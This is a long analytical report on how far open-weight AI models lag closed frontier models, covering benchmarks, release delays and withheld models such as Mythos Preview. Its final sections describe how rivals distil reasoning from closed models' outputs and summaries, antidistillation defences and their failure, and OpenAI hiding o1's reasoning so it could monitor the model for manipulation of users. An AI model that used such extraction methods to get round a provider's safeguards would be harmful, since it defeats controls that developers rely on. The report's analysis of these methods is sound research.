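GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 9 to 19 points on the agentic tests and by no more than 5 on the others. This is partly because the mathematics and science tests are nearly solved, which leaves little room for a gap. Comparing odds instead of percentages largely removes this effect. Opus 4.8's odds of success were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified, and about 1.3 times on FrontierScience, the question-and-answer test furthest from being solved. The agentic gap still looks larger, although each FrontierScience score is uncertain by about three points.

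AISI's and CAISI's lags do not show how long followers need to match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.2 equalled only models released before that jump, and AISI warns against using its figures to predict the next catch-up. The first indication came from GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview.

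In October, Barry reported Epoch AI's estimate of a lag of six to seven months, measured back from that month, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. Z.ai had announced that model 3.7 months after GPT-5.5, which it did not quite match, and 5.3 months after GPT-5.4, which it surpassed. AISI's figures for the previous GLM model are similar. But the leading closed models had reached a score of 171 by October, and Epoch AI cautions that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

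Anthropic's own researchers also saw a quick catch-up. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in September that openly available models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived, about five months after Anthropic announced it. GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are still five points apart on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic sells a competing model, but a company in that position has little commercial reason to exaggerate how good a free rival is.

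### Time horizons

METR's time horizons cover a wider range of software work than cybersecurity alone. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the model.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it pays experts to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon averages over very uneven performance. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

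Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, had a horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then eight and a half months old. If Kimi K2 Thinking was slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lag is instead measured from the next model above it, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and was just under seven months. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, had reached 45 minutes in August, more than five months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed that level.

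Kimi K2 Thinking had looked much better in Moonshot's own results, quoted in *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*. With tools, it scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, ahead of GPT-5 at 41.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 32.0%. Without tools, it scored 22.3% and GPT-5 scored 26.5%, as measured by Artificial Analysis. The model was therefore good at using tools to answer difficult questions, and it fell behind only when it had to complete a whole piece of software work. METR's result may be somewhat too low, since METR ran the model through Novita AI instead of Moonshot's own service.

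The distance between models is also hard to judge from their horizons. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in the same month as Kimi K2 Thinking, had a horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes, three times as long as Kimi's. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A follower can seem to improve quickly until its horizon reaches 30 minutes and then slow down, even if its underlying ability grows steadily. The lag in months avoids this problem because it depends only on when each model reached a given horizon.

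METR's list of time horizons runs to May 2026 but has no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking, so it shows the gap in late 2025, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the abilities of new models as increasingly hard to measure. This mainly affects measurements of the leading models. METR could still test an open model with a horizon of five or six hours and calculate its lag from when closed models reached that level.

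### Coding agents in 2026

The strongest evidence that open models catch up quickly comes from coding. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took about five or six months to match the first dependable agents. In Dborin's figures, the lag on coding tests fell from 15 months to one or two.

People who use the models for their work give a similar account. *Open models recap* (Lambert and Brand, July 2026) describes Brand's first days with Kimi K3. Brand, who builds software at Prime Intellect, put it between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for supervising experiments and writing code, which makes it about three to four and a half months behind. K3's code was simpler and easier to read than that of OpenAI's Codex, but Codex found unusual cases that K3 had missed. K3 was also much slower because Moonshot's service was overloaded. Brand thought that relying on K3 would slow the work down but still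 be practical.

This is one person's opinion, based on one kind of work, and Brand favours open models. Lambert's change of mind is stronger evidence, because Lambert had expected the gap to grow as training became more expensive and now thought it was shrinking.

Results on other kinds of office work are less encouraging. In October, Epoch AI reported a trial in which six models attempted 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design, data tools and short research reports. Each model got one attempt and about as much background as a new employee would get. None could reliably meet Epoch AI's standards. The best closed models did fairly well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate the lag in months, but they were new to every developer, and success required more than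 passing an automatic check.

METR's findings suggest why the gap between models might be wider on such work. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when the whole result was judged, not just the part a program can check. If followers have concentrated on coding tasks with automatic checks, they could be three months behind on those tasks and much further behind on others.

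The overall scores of the best open-weight model don't show whether open models are falling further behind on agentic tasks. In early December 2026, by Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts it 11 to 12 points below the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Both indexes average many kinds of task, so a model could be close to the leader in coding and far behind on long projects, or the reverse, and get the same score.

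### Why long tasks could widen a gap

Small errors add up over a long task. Suppose a task fails if any step goes wrong, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance of finishing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ:

| Number of steps | 99% reliable per step | 98% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |

A one-point difference in success rate per step becomes a 24-point difference over 100 steps. The more reliable model can complete 69 steps before its chance of success falls to half, while the other can complete only 34.

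This explains a wider score gap, but a longer lag would need another cause. If the leader was 98% reliable per step six months ago, it finished 13% of the 100-step tasks then, as the follower does now. The follower is therefore six months behind on both short and long tasks.

Short tests may miss real differences between models. On 70 single-step tasks, random error would easily hide the difference between a leader that succeeds 99% of the time and a follower that succeeds 98% of the time, and an evaluator might conclude that the follower had caught up with today's leader. If each of the 70 tasks had 100 steps, with the same success rates per step, the leader would finish about 37% of them and the follower about 13%, a difference the evaluator would almost certainly notice. In that case, the short test would understate the follower's lag and the long test would measure it more accurately.

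Another possibility is that long tasks require abilities that single steps don't. Real agents can notice a mistake and go back. If two models each make an error on 1% of steps, but one repairs half of its errors, that model succeeds 61% of the time over 100 steps and the other 37%, although they would tie on a test of single steps. A follower could quickly copy the leader's skill at individual steps but take longer to learn how to recover from errors.

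AISI's long exercise is only weak evidence for which explanation applies. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which looks more like a single obstacle than a steady accumulation of small errors. AISI notes that such a stall could mean the model lacked the specialist skill for that step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

Practice on long tasks is also expensive. At Z.ai's advertised price, a full run of AISI's exercise with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46. R1's training used groups of 16 attempts at each problem, and a group that size would cost about $740 at that rate. A developer pays less than the retail price to run its own model, but still far more than it would for a mathematics question answered in a few thousand tokens. Developers also need realistic practice environments, which take skilled people to build. When Lambert and Brand visited Chinese laboratories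 in April 2026, they were surprised at how little outside training data the laboratories seemed to buy. By July they were hearing of new Chinese suppliers and more interest in buying, though Brand was not sure how far to trust what the laboratories had told them. If this spending has begun, its effects would show mainly in models released after Kimi K3.

The software around the model could also affect long tasks more than short ones, because the model depends on it at every step. CAISI gave all models the same simple agent on most of its agentic tests, while METR tries several kinds of agent software on a small set of tasks before choosing one for each model. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. None of the three published a comparison showing how much of the gap better software would close.

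Lower prices partly offset this disadvantage. AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, not the same budget. A full run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, which would buy nearly two runs with GLM-5.2. In the example above, two independent attempts would raise the 98% model's chance of succeeding at least once from 13% to 25%, about halfway to the leader's 37%. This helps only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded.

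### Whether the gap reopened

Arranged by date, the estimates for agentic work do not show a gap that closed with R1 and then opened again. The lags here run to each open model's release or announcement:

| Open-weight model | Evidence | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Models of January to September 2025 | AISI, internal cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | METR, time horizon | 7 to 8.5 months |
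| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | AISI, short tasks | 5 months |
| | AISI, long exercise | at least 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI, short tasks | 4 months |
| | AISI, long exercise | nearly 7 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Brand's coding work | 3 to 4.5 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Epoch AI, cyber index | 3.5 to 5.5 months |

Most likely, open models were already well behind on agentic work when R1 appeared, and few people noticed because they were comparing mathematics scores. The gap became visible as agentic tests became more common, then narrowed during 2026 in coding and on short cyber tasks.

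The case is weaker for the longest tasks. Open models probably trail by more there, but the direct evidence covers only two models on one evaluator's exercises, and there are no comparable results from early 2025. Factors other than length also separate leaders from followers. Epoch AI measured a seven-month lag on IKEA furniture assembly using questions about photos, which required no long chain of actions. Unfamiliar material may matter as much as the number of steps. A METR time horizon for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 would help separate the effects of unfamiliarity and length, because METR's tasks are private and range from minutes to many hours.

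## Models finished long before release or never released

Nearly all of these estimates compare the dates when outsiders could first use each model. Developers finish their models before then, sometimes months earlier, and never release some of them. If the leaders now hold models back longer than they used to, open-weight developers could seem to be catching up while actually falling further behind.

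### Correcting a lag for release delays

The true lag is the time between the leader finishing a model of a given ability and the follower finishing one as good. It differs from the public lag by the two developers' delays before release:

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a leader finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 May, and a follower finishes an equal one on 1 September and releases it on 1 October. The public lag, from May to October, is five months. The true lag, from January to September, is eight months, which is the public lag plus the leader's four-month wait minus the follower's one-month wait. If both developers wait equally long, the public lag equals the true lag.

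The follower's delay between finishing a model and releasing it is harder to find than the leader's. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 11 days after announcing it, and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro after 12 days. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic's researchers treated it as openly available in September, so its weights were out within seven weeks. But neither company has said how long it had the finished model before announcing it. Scaling01 suggests that American laboratories' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the gap, which is a guess at how much longer the leader's delay is than the follower's.

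### GPT-4 and Mythos Preview

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues, which puts the end of training in early August 2022. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes OpenAI as saying that it began recruiting outside experts to test the model that month. It is unclear how much OpenAI improved GPT-4 between August and its release in March 2023, so the August version may have been weaker than the released one.

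Anthropic's Mythos Preview has a more complicated history:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives it to selected partners |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government order |
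| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The first two dates come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Anthropic decided against a general release largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It instead offered the model, for defensive work only, to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes them as a single new model with different safeguards, so Fable 5 is not a late release of Mythos Preview, which never became generally available.

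Scaling01 considered the two models about equally capable, however, so Fable 5's launch can stand for the date on which the public got a model of that level, 105 days after Anthropic's staff did. The formula then gives these results:

| Leader and follower | Public lag | Leader's known delay | True lag, before subtracting the follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B | 16.3 months | 7.2 months | 23.5 months |
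| o1 and DeepSeek R1 | 1.5 months | at least 2.8 months | at least 4.3 months |
| Mythos Preview's level and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4.5 months | 3.5 months | 7.9 months |

The delay for o1 is a minimum because it starts on the day OpenAI published the model's scores. It ends on the day ChatGPT users got the model. The delay in the last row ends when K3.1 Pro was announced, assuming that K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview because K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index.

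The correction lengthens every lag, but the corrected lag still fell by 66% from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, compared with 73% for the public lag. For the corrected lag not to have fallen at all, Anthropic would have needed a model at Fable 5's level 19 months before releasing it.

For Kimi K3, the effect of the correction depends on the index. On the ECI, K3's lag of 4.4 months is measured from the release of GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview nine days earlier, so the corrected lag is only slightly longer, at 4.7 months. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, K3's lag of 1.2 months is measured from Fable 5. If Mythos Preview would also have beaten K3 on that index, which seems likely, the lag there rises to 4.7 months too. K3's short lag on the Artificial Analysis index may therefore be due more to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview than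 to Moonshot's speed.

Even 4.7 months may be too short, since OpenAI must have finished GPT-5.4 Pro some time before releasing it. Moonshot's own delay before release would reduce the figure. Counting from February instead of April adds six weeks to scaling01's forecast of 11 months to match Mythos Preview.

### Whether long delays are new

Cloutier and colleagues say that delays for safety testing are "not a new phenomenon", in reply to the objection that longer testing makes recent catch-up times look too short. They assume that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February, 114 days before the release of Fable 5. That wait is about half of GPT-4's 218 days.

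The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 114 days begin with one model and end with another. Mythos Preview reached selected partners about seven weeks after its assumed finish and was never released to the public. Two models also can't show what was normal in either period, and the delay before GPT-4's release may have been unusually long.

Scores give the reply some support. In early March 2023, the still-unreleased GPT-4 was about six ECI points better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI was selling at the time. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, estimated the same kind of hidden lead for Anthropic in 2026, using a METR chart that dates each internal model by when most employees could use it. From late February to late September, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one, or 5.4 points if Fable 5 is not counted as public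 during the weeks it was suspended. These points are on Anthropic's own version of the ECI and may not be quite the same size as Epoch AI's, but the hidden lead in 2026 does not look much larger than OpenAI's was before GPT-4 came out.

Gaining five points takes about four months at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, or two and a half months at the 25 points a year that scaling01 calculated for Anthropic.

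### Withdrawn models and blocked abilities

The US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5 became public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as Fortune (2026) also reported.

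Lag estimates usually ignore such interruptions because they count from the day a model first became available. K3 came 37 days after Fable 5's launch but only 15 days after its return. The 37-day figure is better for judging Moonshot, since Anthropic had shown in early June what was possible. But customers outside Anthropic had been able to use Fable 5 for only 18 days before K3 arrived.

A company can also release a model but block some of its abilities. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic's tests found Fable 5 about as good as Opus 4.8 at such work, while Mythos 5, which has the same weights, was far better. An open-weight model will therefore look much closer to Anthropic in cybersecurity if the evaluator compares it with Fable 5, the public product, rather than Mythos 5. The comparison with Mythos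 5 is more useful to a hospital worried about attackers, because it better shows how long the most dangerous abilities remain under one company's control.

### The models held back in late 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that by November 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back releases even if that hurt the company.

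The sources were anonymous and gave no scores, so "far more powerful" can't be converted into months. But there is some public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, confirmed part of this on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argued for slowing AI development without stopping it. He wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the filters that detect misuse (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. As a result, newer models may finish training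 well before their first internal use, the date of which is the best marker available for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic made a separate decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Johnson's article doesn't distinguish this delay from the pause in releases, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, specifies that the six weeks apply to pretraining. A pause in training gives followers time to catch up with Anthropic's best model, whereas a pause in releases shortens only the public lag. A pause in releases may even set followers back, because they can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use.

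### How far the two lags can diverge

If the follower's delay stays the same, the public lag shrinks whenever the leader's delay grows by more than the true lag does. Suppose the follower releases its models without delay, the true lag grows from six months to eight, and the leader's delay grows from two months to five. The public lag then falls from four months to three, and an analyst who sees only release dates would conclude that open models are gaining.

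In the extreme case, all the leading companies stop releasing new models. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 ECI points in early 2026. If they kept gaining 14 points a year, they would match the last public model in about seven months, even if the leaders had built better models by then without releasing them.

A pause by Anthropic alone would have much less effect, because its rivals' releases would keep raising the public frontier. Amodei describes the American companies as "rarely more than a few months apart", which suggests that one company can hide a lead of only a few months. The gap could grow much larger if OpenAI and Google also held back their best models.

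A few months of delay before release is too little to explain the fall in the lag from GPT-4's 16 months, but it could reverse a trend within the reasoning era. On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, the lag between release dates fell from 4.3 months for DeepSeek's R1 to 2.1 months for K3.1 Pro. If the leaders' delay between finishing and releasing a model grew by more than 2.2 months over that time, and the followers' delay stayed the same, the lag between the dates the models were finished rose.

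Faster progress also means that each month of delay before release hides more improvement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the rate, a three-month delay hides as much progress as a six-month delay did before. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* similarly suggests that two months of inside information from working at an AI company could be worth far more once progress speeds up.

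### What developers would have to disclose

Developers could settle most of this by publishing three facts about each major model: when training ended, when it first became widely available to staff, and how it scored at that point on an index that also covers public models. Leaders and followers would both have to do this, because the formula uses both of their delays. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview included the date of first internal use, so publishing at least that much is practical.

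The full record is harder to obtain. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. That is a good reason to withhold training methods, but a date and an overall score, published a few months late, would do little to help a rival.

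Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments of internal training runs and to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could record the dates and scores even if the companies kept their methods secret.

Others propose limiting the hidden lead directly. Brinton proposes that laboratories use only publicly released models for their own research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would let a model help build its successor only after at least 90 days in public use. Either rule would give the leaders a strong reason to release their best models, which would make lags measured from public releases more accurate. It would also put pressure on them to release models that, according to Mills's sources, many of their own employees consider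 unsafe.

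## Copying reasoning through model outputs, and hiding the reasoning to prevent it

When a developer releases a model publicly, rivals learn what is possible and can train on the model's outputs. This training, called distillation, became more valuable with reasoning models because a reasoning trace contains the method as well as the answer. OpenAI hid o1's traces from the start, and the other leading closed developers now show only summaries. American companies still accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models on an enormous scale. If the accusations are true, rivals catch up quickly partly because they have access that the leaders could restrict.

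### How a student learns from a teacher's reasoning

Distillation on reasoning traces takes four steps:

1. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics.
2. The stronger model, called the teacher, writes out one or more full solutions to each problem.
3. A program discards the solutions that end in a wrong answer.
4. The developer fine-tunes the weaker model, called the student, on the rest. This makes the student more likely to write each token of the teacher's solution, given the tokens before it.

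The word "distillation" originally meant something richer. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it knows. Suppose the teacher gives "so" 60%, "therefore" 30% and "but" 10%, and then writes "so". A student that trains on the text learns only that "so" came next. A student that trains on the full probabilities also learns that "therefore" would have been reasonable. If *q* is the student's own probability for a word, training reduces one of these two quantities:

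text only: −log *q*(so)

full probabilities: −0.6 log *q*(so) − 0.3 log *q*(therefore) − 0.1 log *q*(but)

A company can use the full output probabilities of its own models, and anyone can use those of an open-weight model. Customers of a closed model generally have to work from its text.

When DeepSeek released R1, it showed how much models can learn from a relatively small amount of text. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates contain about 4 billion tokens. That is less than 0.03% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3-Base.

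| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

According to a note in Epoch AI's article, these students learned from R1's full probabilities. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) instead cites DeepSeek's work as an example of ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's written answers, which matches DeepSeek's own description. The difference matters because a customer of a closed model could train a student the same way only if written answers are enough.

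The students learned mathematics much better than science. The 7-billion-parameter student beat o1-preview by 11 points on AIME but trailed it by 24 points on GPQA Diamond. The largest student scored 23 points higher on AIME and three points lower on GPQA Diamond than QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size that Alibaba had released two months earlier. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what R1's traces added.

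A model can be trained further after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues trained a set of small models on the same mathematics problems using distillation, reinforcement learning, or one after the other. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and the combination did best. But distillation was better at increasing the number of problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts.

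Reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to reward, which is why R1 depended on a good base model. Distillation helps by making a first success on a hard problem more likely. A follower could therefore use a few traces from a leader to get started on a kind of problem, and then improve by its own trial and error.

### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

When OpenAI launched o1, it gave both safety and commercial reasons for hiding the raw reasoning. It wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. OpenAI argued that monitoring would work only if the model could reason freely, so it would not train the reasoning to follow its content policies. It did not want to show customers the unfiltered result. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Customers saw a model-written summary instead.

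Closed models now normally hide their full reasoning. The GPT, Claude and Gemini services all return a summary of it with the final answer, according to Javaheri and colleagues. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, found that summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a median length of about 590 tokens, roughly a quarter as long as the hidden reasoning. Hiding the traces also disadvantages honest customers, because a full trace helps them judge how a model reached its answer (*Hiding in Plain Sight*, 2026).

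Open-weight developers can't hide their models' reasoning, because anyone who runs a model sees every token it produces. Since January 2025, anyone has been able to get long examples of machine reasoning from R1. By hiding their models' reasoning, the leaders can therefore now protect only what those models do better than the best open-weight model, not the basic skill of reasoning step by step.

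### Whether summaries still teach a student

In 2026, two groups tested whether a summary and an answer reveal enough to train another model on. Zhang and colleagues, at Cornell Tech, collected answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini. They trained one copy of a small Llama model directly on this material, and another on longer reasoning they reconstructed from it. They used only about 10,000 problems. The first copy scored 16.4% on MATH-500 and the second scored 52.4%.

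The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because Meta's technical report on Llama 3 gives 51.9% for the same model on the full MATH test before any of this training. The conditions were not identical, but training on the reconstructed reasoning may have done little more than avoid the damage caused by training on bare summaries. Zhang and colleagues saw similar damage in a Qwen model, whose MATH-500 score fell from 71.2% to 61.0% when they trained it on R1's answers alone.

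Another result from *TraceForge* (2026) is better evidence that something passed from teacher to student. On JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics questions, a Qwen model scored 31.6% after training on reasoning reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's output, compared with 19.7% after training on traces from the much weaker open model that served as the basis for the reconstruction. The method did worse on programming, which *TraceForge* links to differences in style and format.

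Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning afterwards, as a real developer probably would. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT, they could compare a student trained on reasoning rebuilt from summaries with one trained on the full hidden traces. After reinforcement learning, the two students performed about equally. The companies approved publication.

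These experiments covered only mathematics and used student models with no more than 3 billion parameters. A summary may be enough for a small student, which has much to learn from any competent teacher, but a follower whose model is already close to the leader's may need the details that a summary omits. Still, the results show that hiding the traces is a weaker barrier than tests without reinforcement learning had suggested.

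### Defences that change the text

Some researchers have tried to let customers see the reasoning while making it useless for training. The best-known method comes from Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The teacher normally picks each token according to its probability *p*. Their method multiplies that probability by a second factor:

adjusted probability ∝ *p* × e^(*λ*Δ)

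Here Δ estimates how much worse a student would do on a chosen test if it trained on that token, and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. The company does not know who will copy its model, so it calculates Δ with a small stand-in student. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, and *λ*Δ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, which is more harmful to a student. The adjusted probabilities are 36% and 64%. Over a long trace, many such choices produce text that still leads to an answer but is poor training data for a student.

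Savani and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter student. The teacher could still answer 70% of problems correctly while training on its traces left the student worse than before. When they made the teacher's choices more random instead, causing the same harm to the student meant letting the teacher's accuracy fall to 20%.

Later work found larger drawbacks and smaller benefits. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) shows that the altered traces contain odd words, grammatical errors and incoherent passages, which make them unpleasant for paying customers to read. *Hiding in Plain Sight* adds that these flaws make the traces easy to recognise.

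Javaheri and colleagues then tested whether the harm to students lasts. They set the defence at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. They doubt any company would accept even the mildest setting, which would lower a model's accuracy from 80% to 72%. Immediately after distillation, the students did worse, as intended. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up with a student that had learned from unaltered traces. The harm lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher also performed very badly.

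*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, a 2025 paper, proposes rewriting the trace after the teacher has found its answer, which avoids the loss of accuracy. It reports success against students of up to 32 billion parameters. But Javaheri and colleagues know of no earlier study of such defences that trained the students further with reinforcement learning, so the method's protection may also be temporary.

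All these methods face the same difficulty, which is that the reasoning a user needs can also be good training material for a rival. A mathematician who asks for a proof, for example, needs every step. Javaheri and colleagues expect systems that look for patterns across many requests to work better, although current ones seem to detect copying mainly after it has happened.

A company can protect a model's abilities in a subject by refusing requests about it, if few customers need that subject. Anthropic's Fable 5 blocks most cybersecurity requests, and the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attempt by Z.ai to distil Fable's abilities in that field. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up on Fable and turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which had weaker safeguards. If that is right, one company's refusal delays a follower only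 as long as its rivals refuse too.

### The accusations and the replies

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking its terms of service by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of one request and the model's reply. Anthropic said the three had concentrated on agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. In September it accused seven Chinese companies, and most of the volumes it gave were much larger.

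The last column below uses an assumption that Epoch AI takes from Lambert, of about 10,000 tokens per exchange:

| Company | Period | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | to February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | to February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | to February 2026 | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 4 billion |
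| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.5 trillion |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 230 billion |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121 billion |

DeepSeek's volume in the first accusation was less than half the 4 billion tokens used to train the R1-distilled Qwen models. The other volumes matched or exceeded that amount, some many times over. The token figures are very rough, and not every exchange became training material. Anthropic says that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software.

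Other American companies made similar complaints. In February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google published its own report on distillation that year. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

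The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had replied when TechInformed reported the accusation. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, reported that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June, when a letter from Anthropic first named it. Park (2026), in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*, found no response from Moonshot in July. In its work on R1, DeepSeek had already denied that it deliberately used OpenAI's answers.

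China's Ministry of Commerce replied on the industry's behalf that there was no evidence for the accusations over K3, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translation by CSET). It also argued that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them. After several US agencies issued a joint warning in September, the ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

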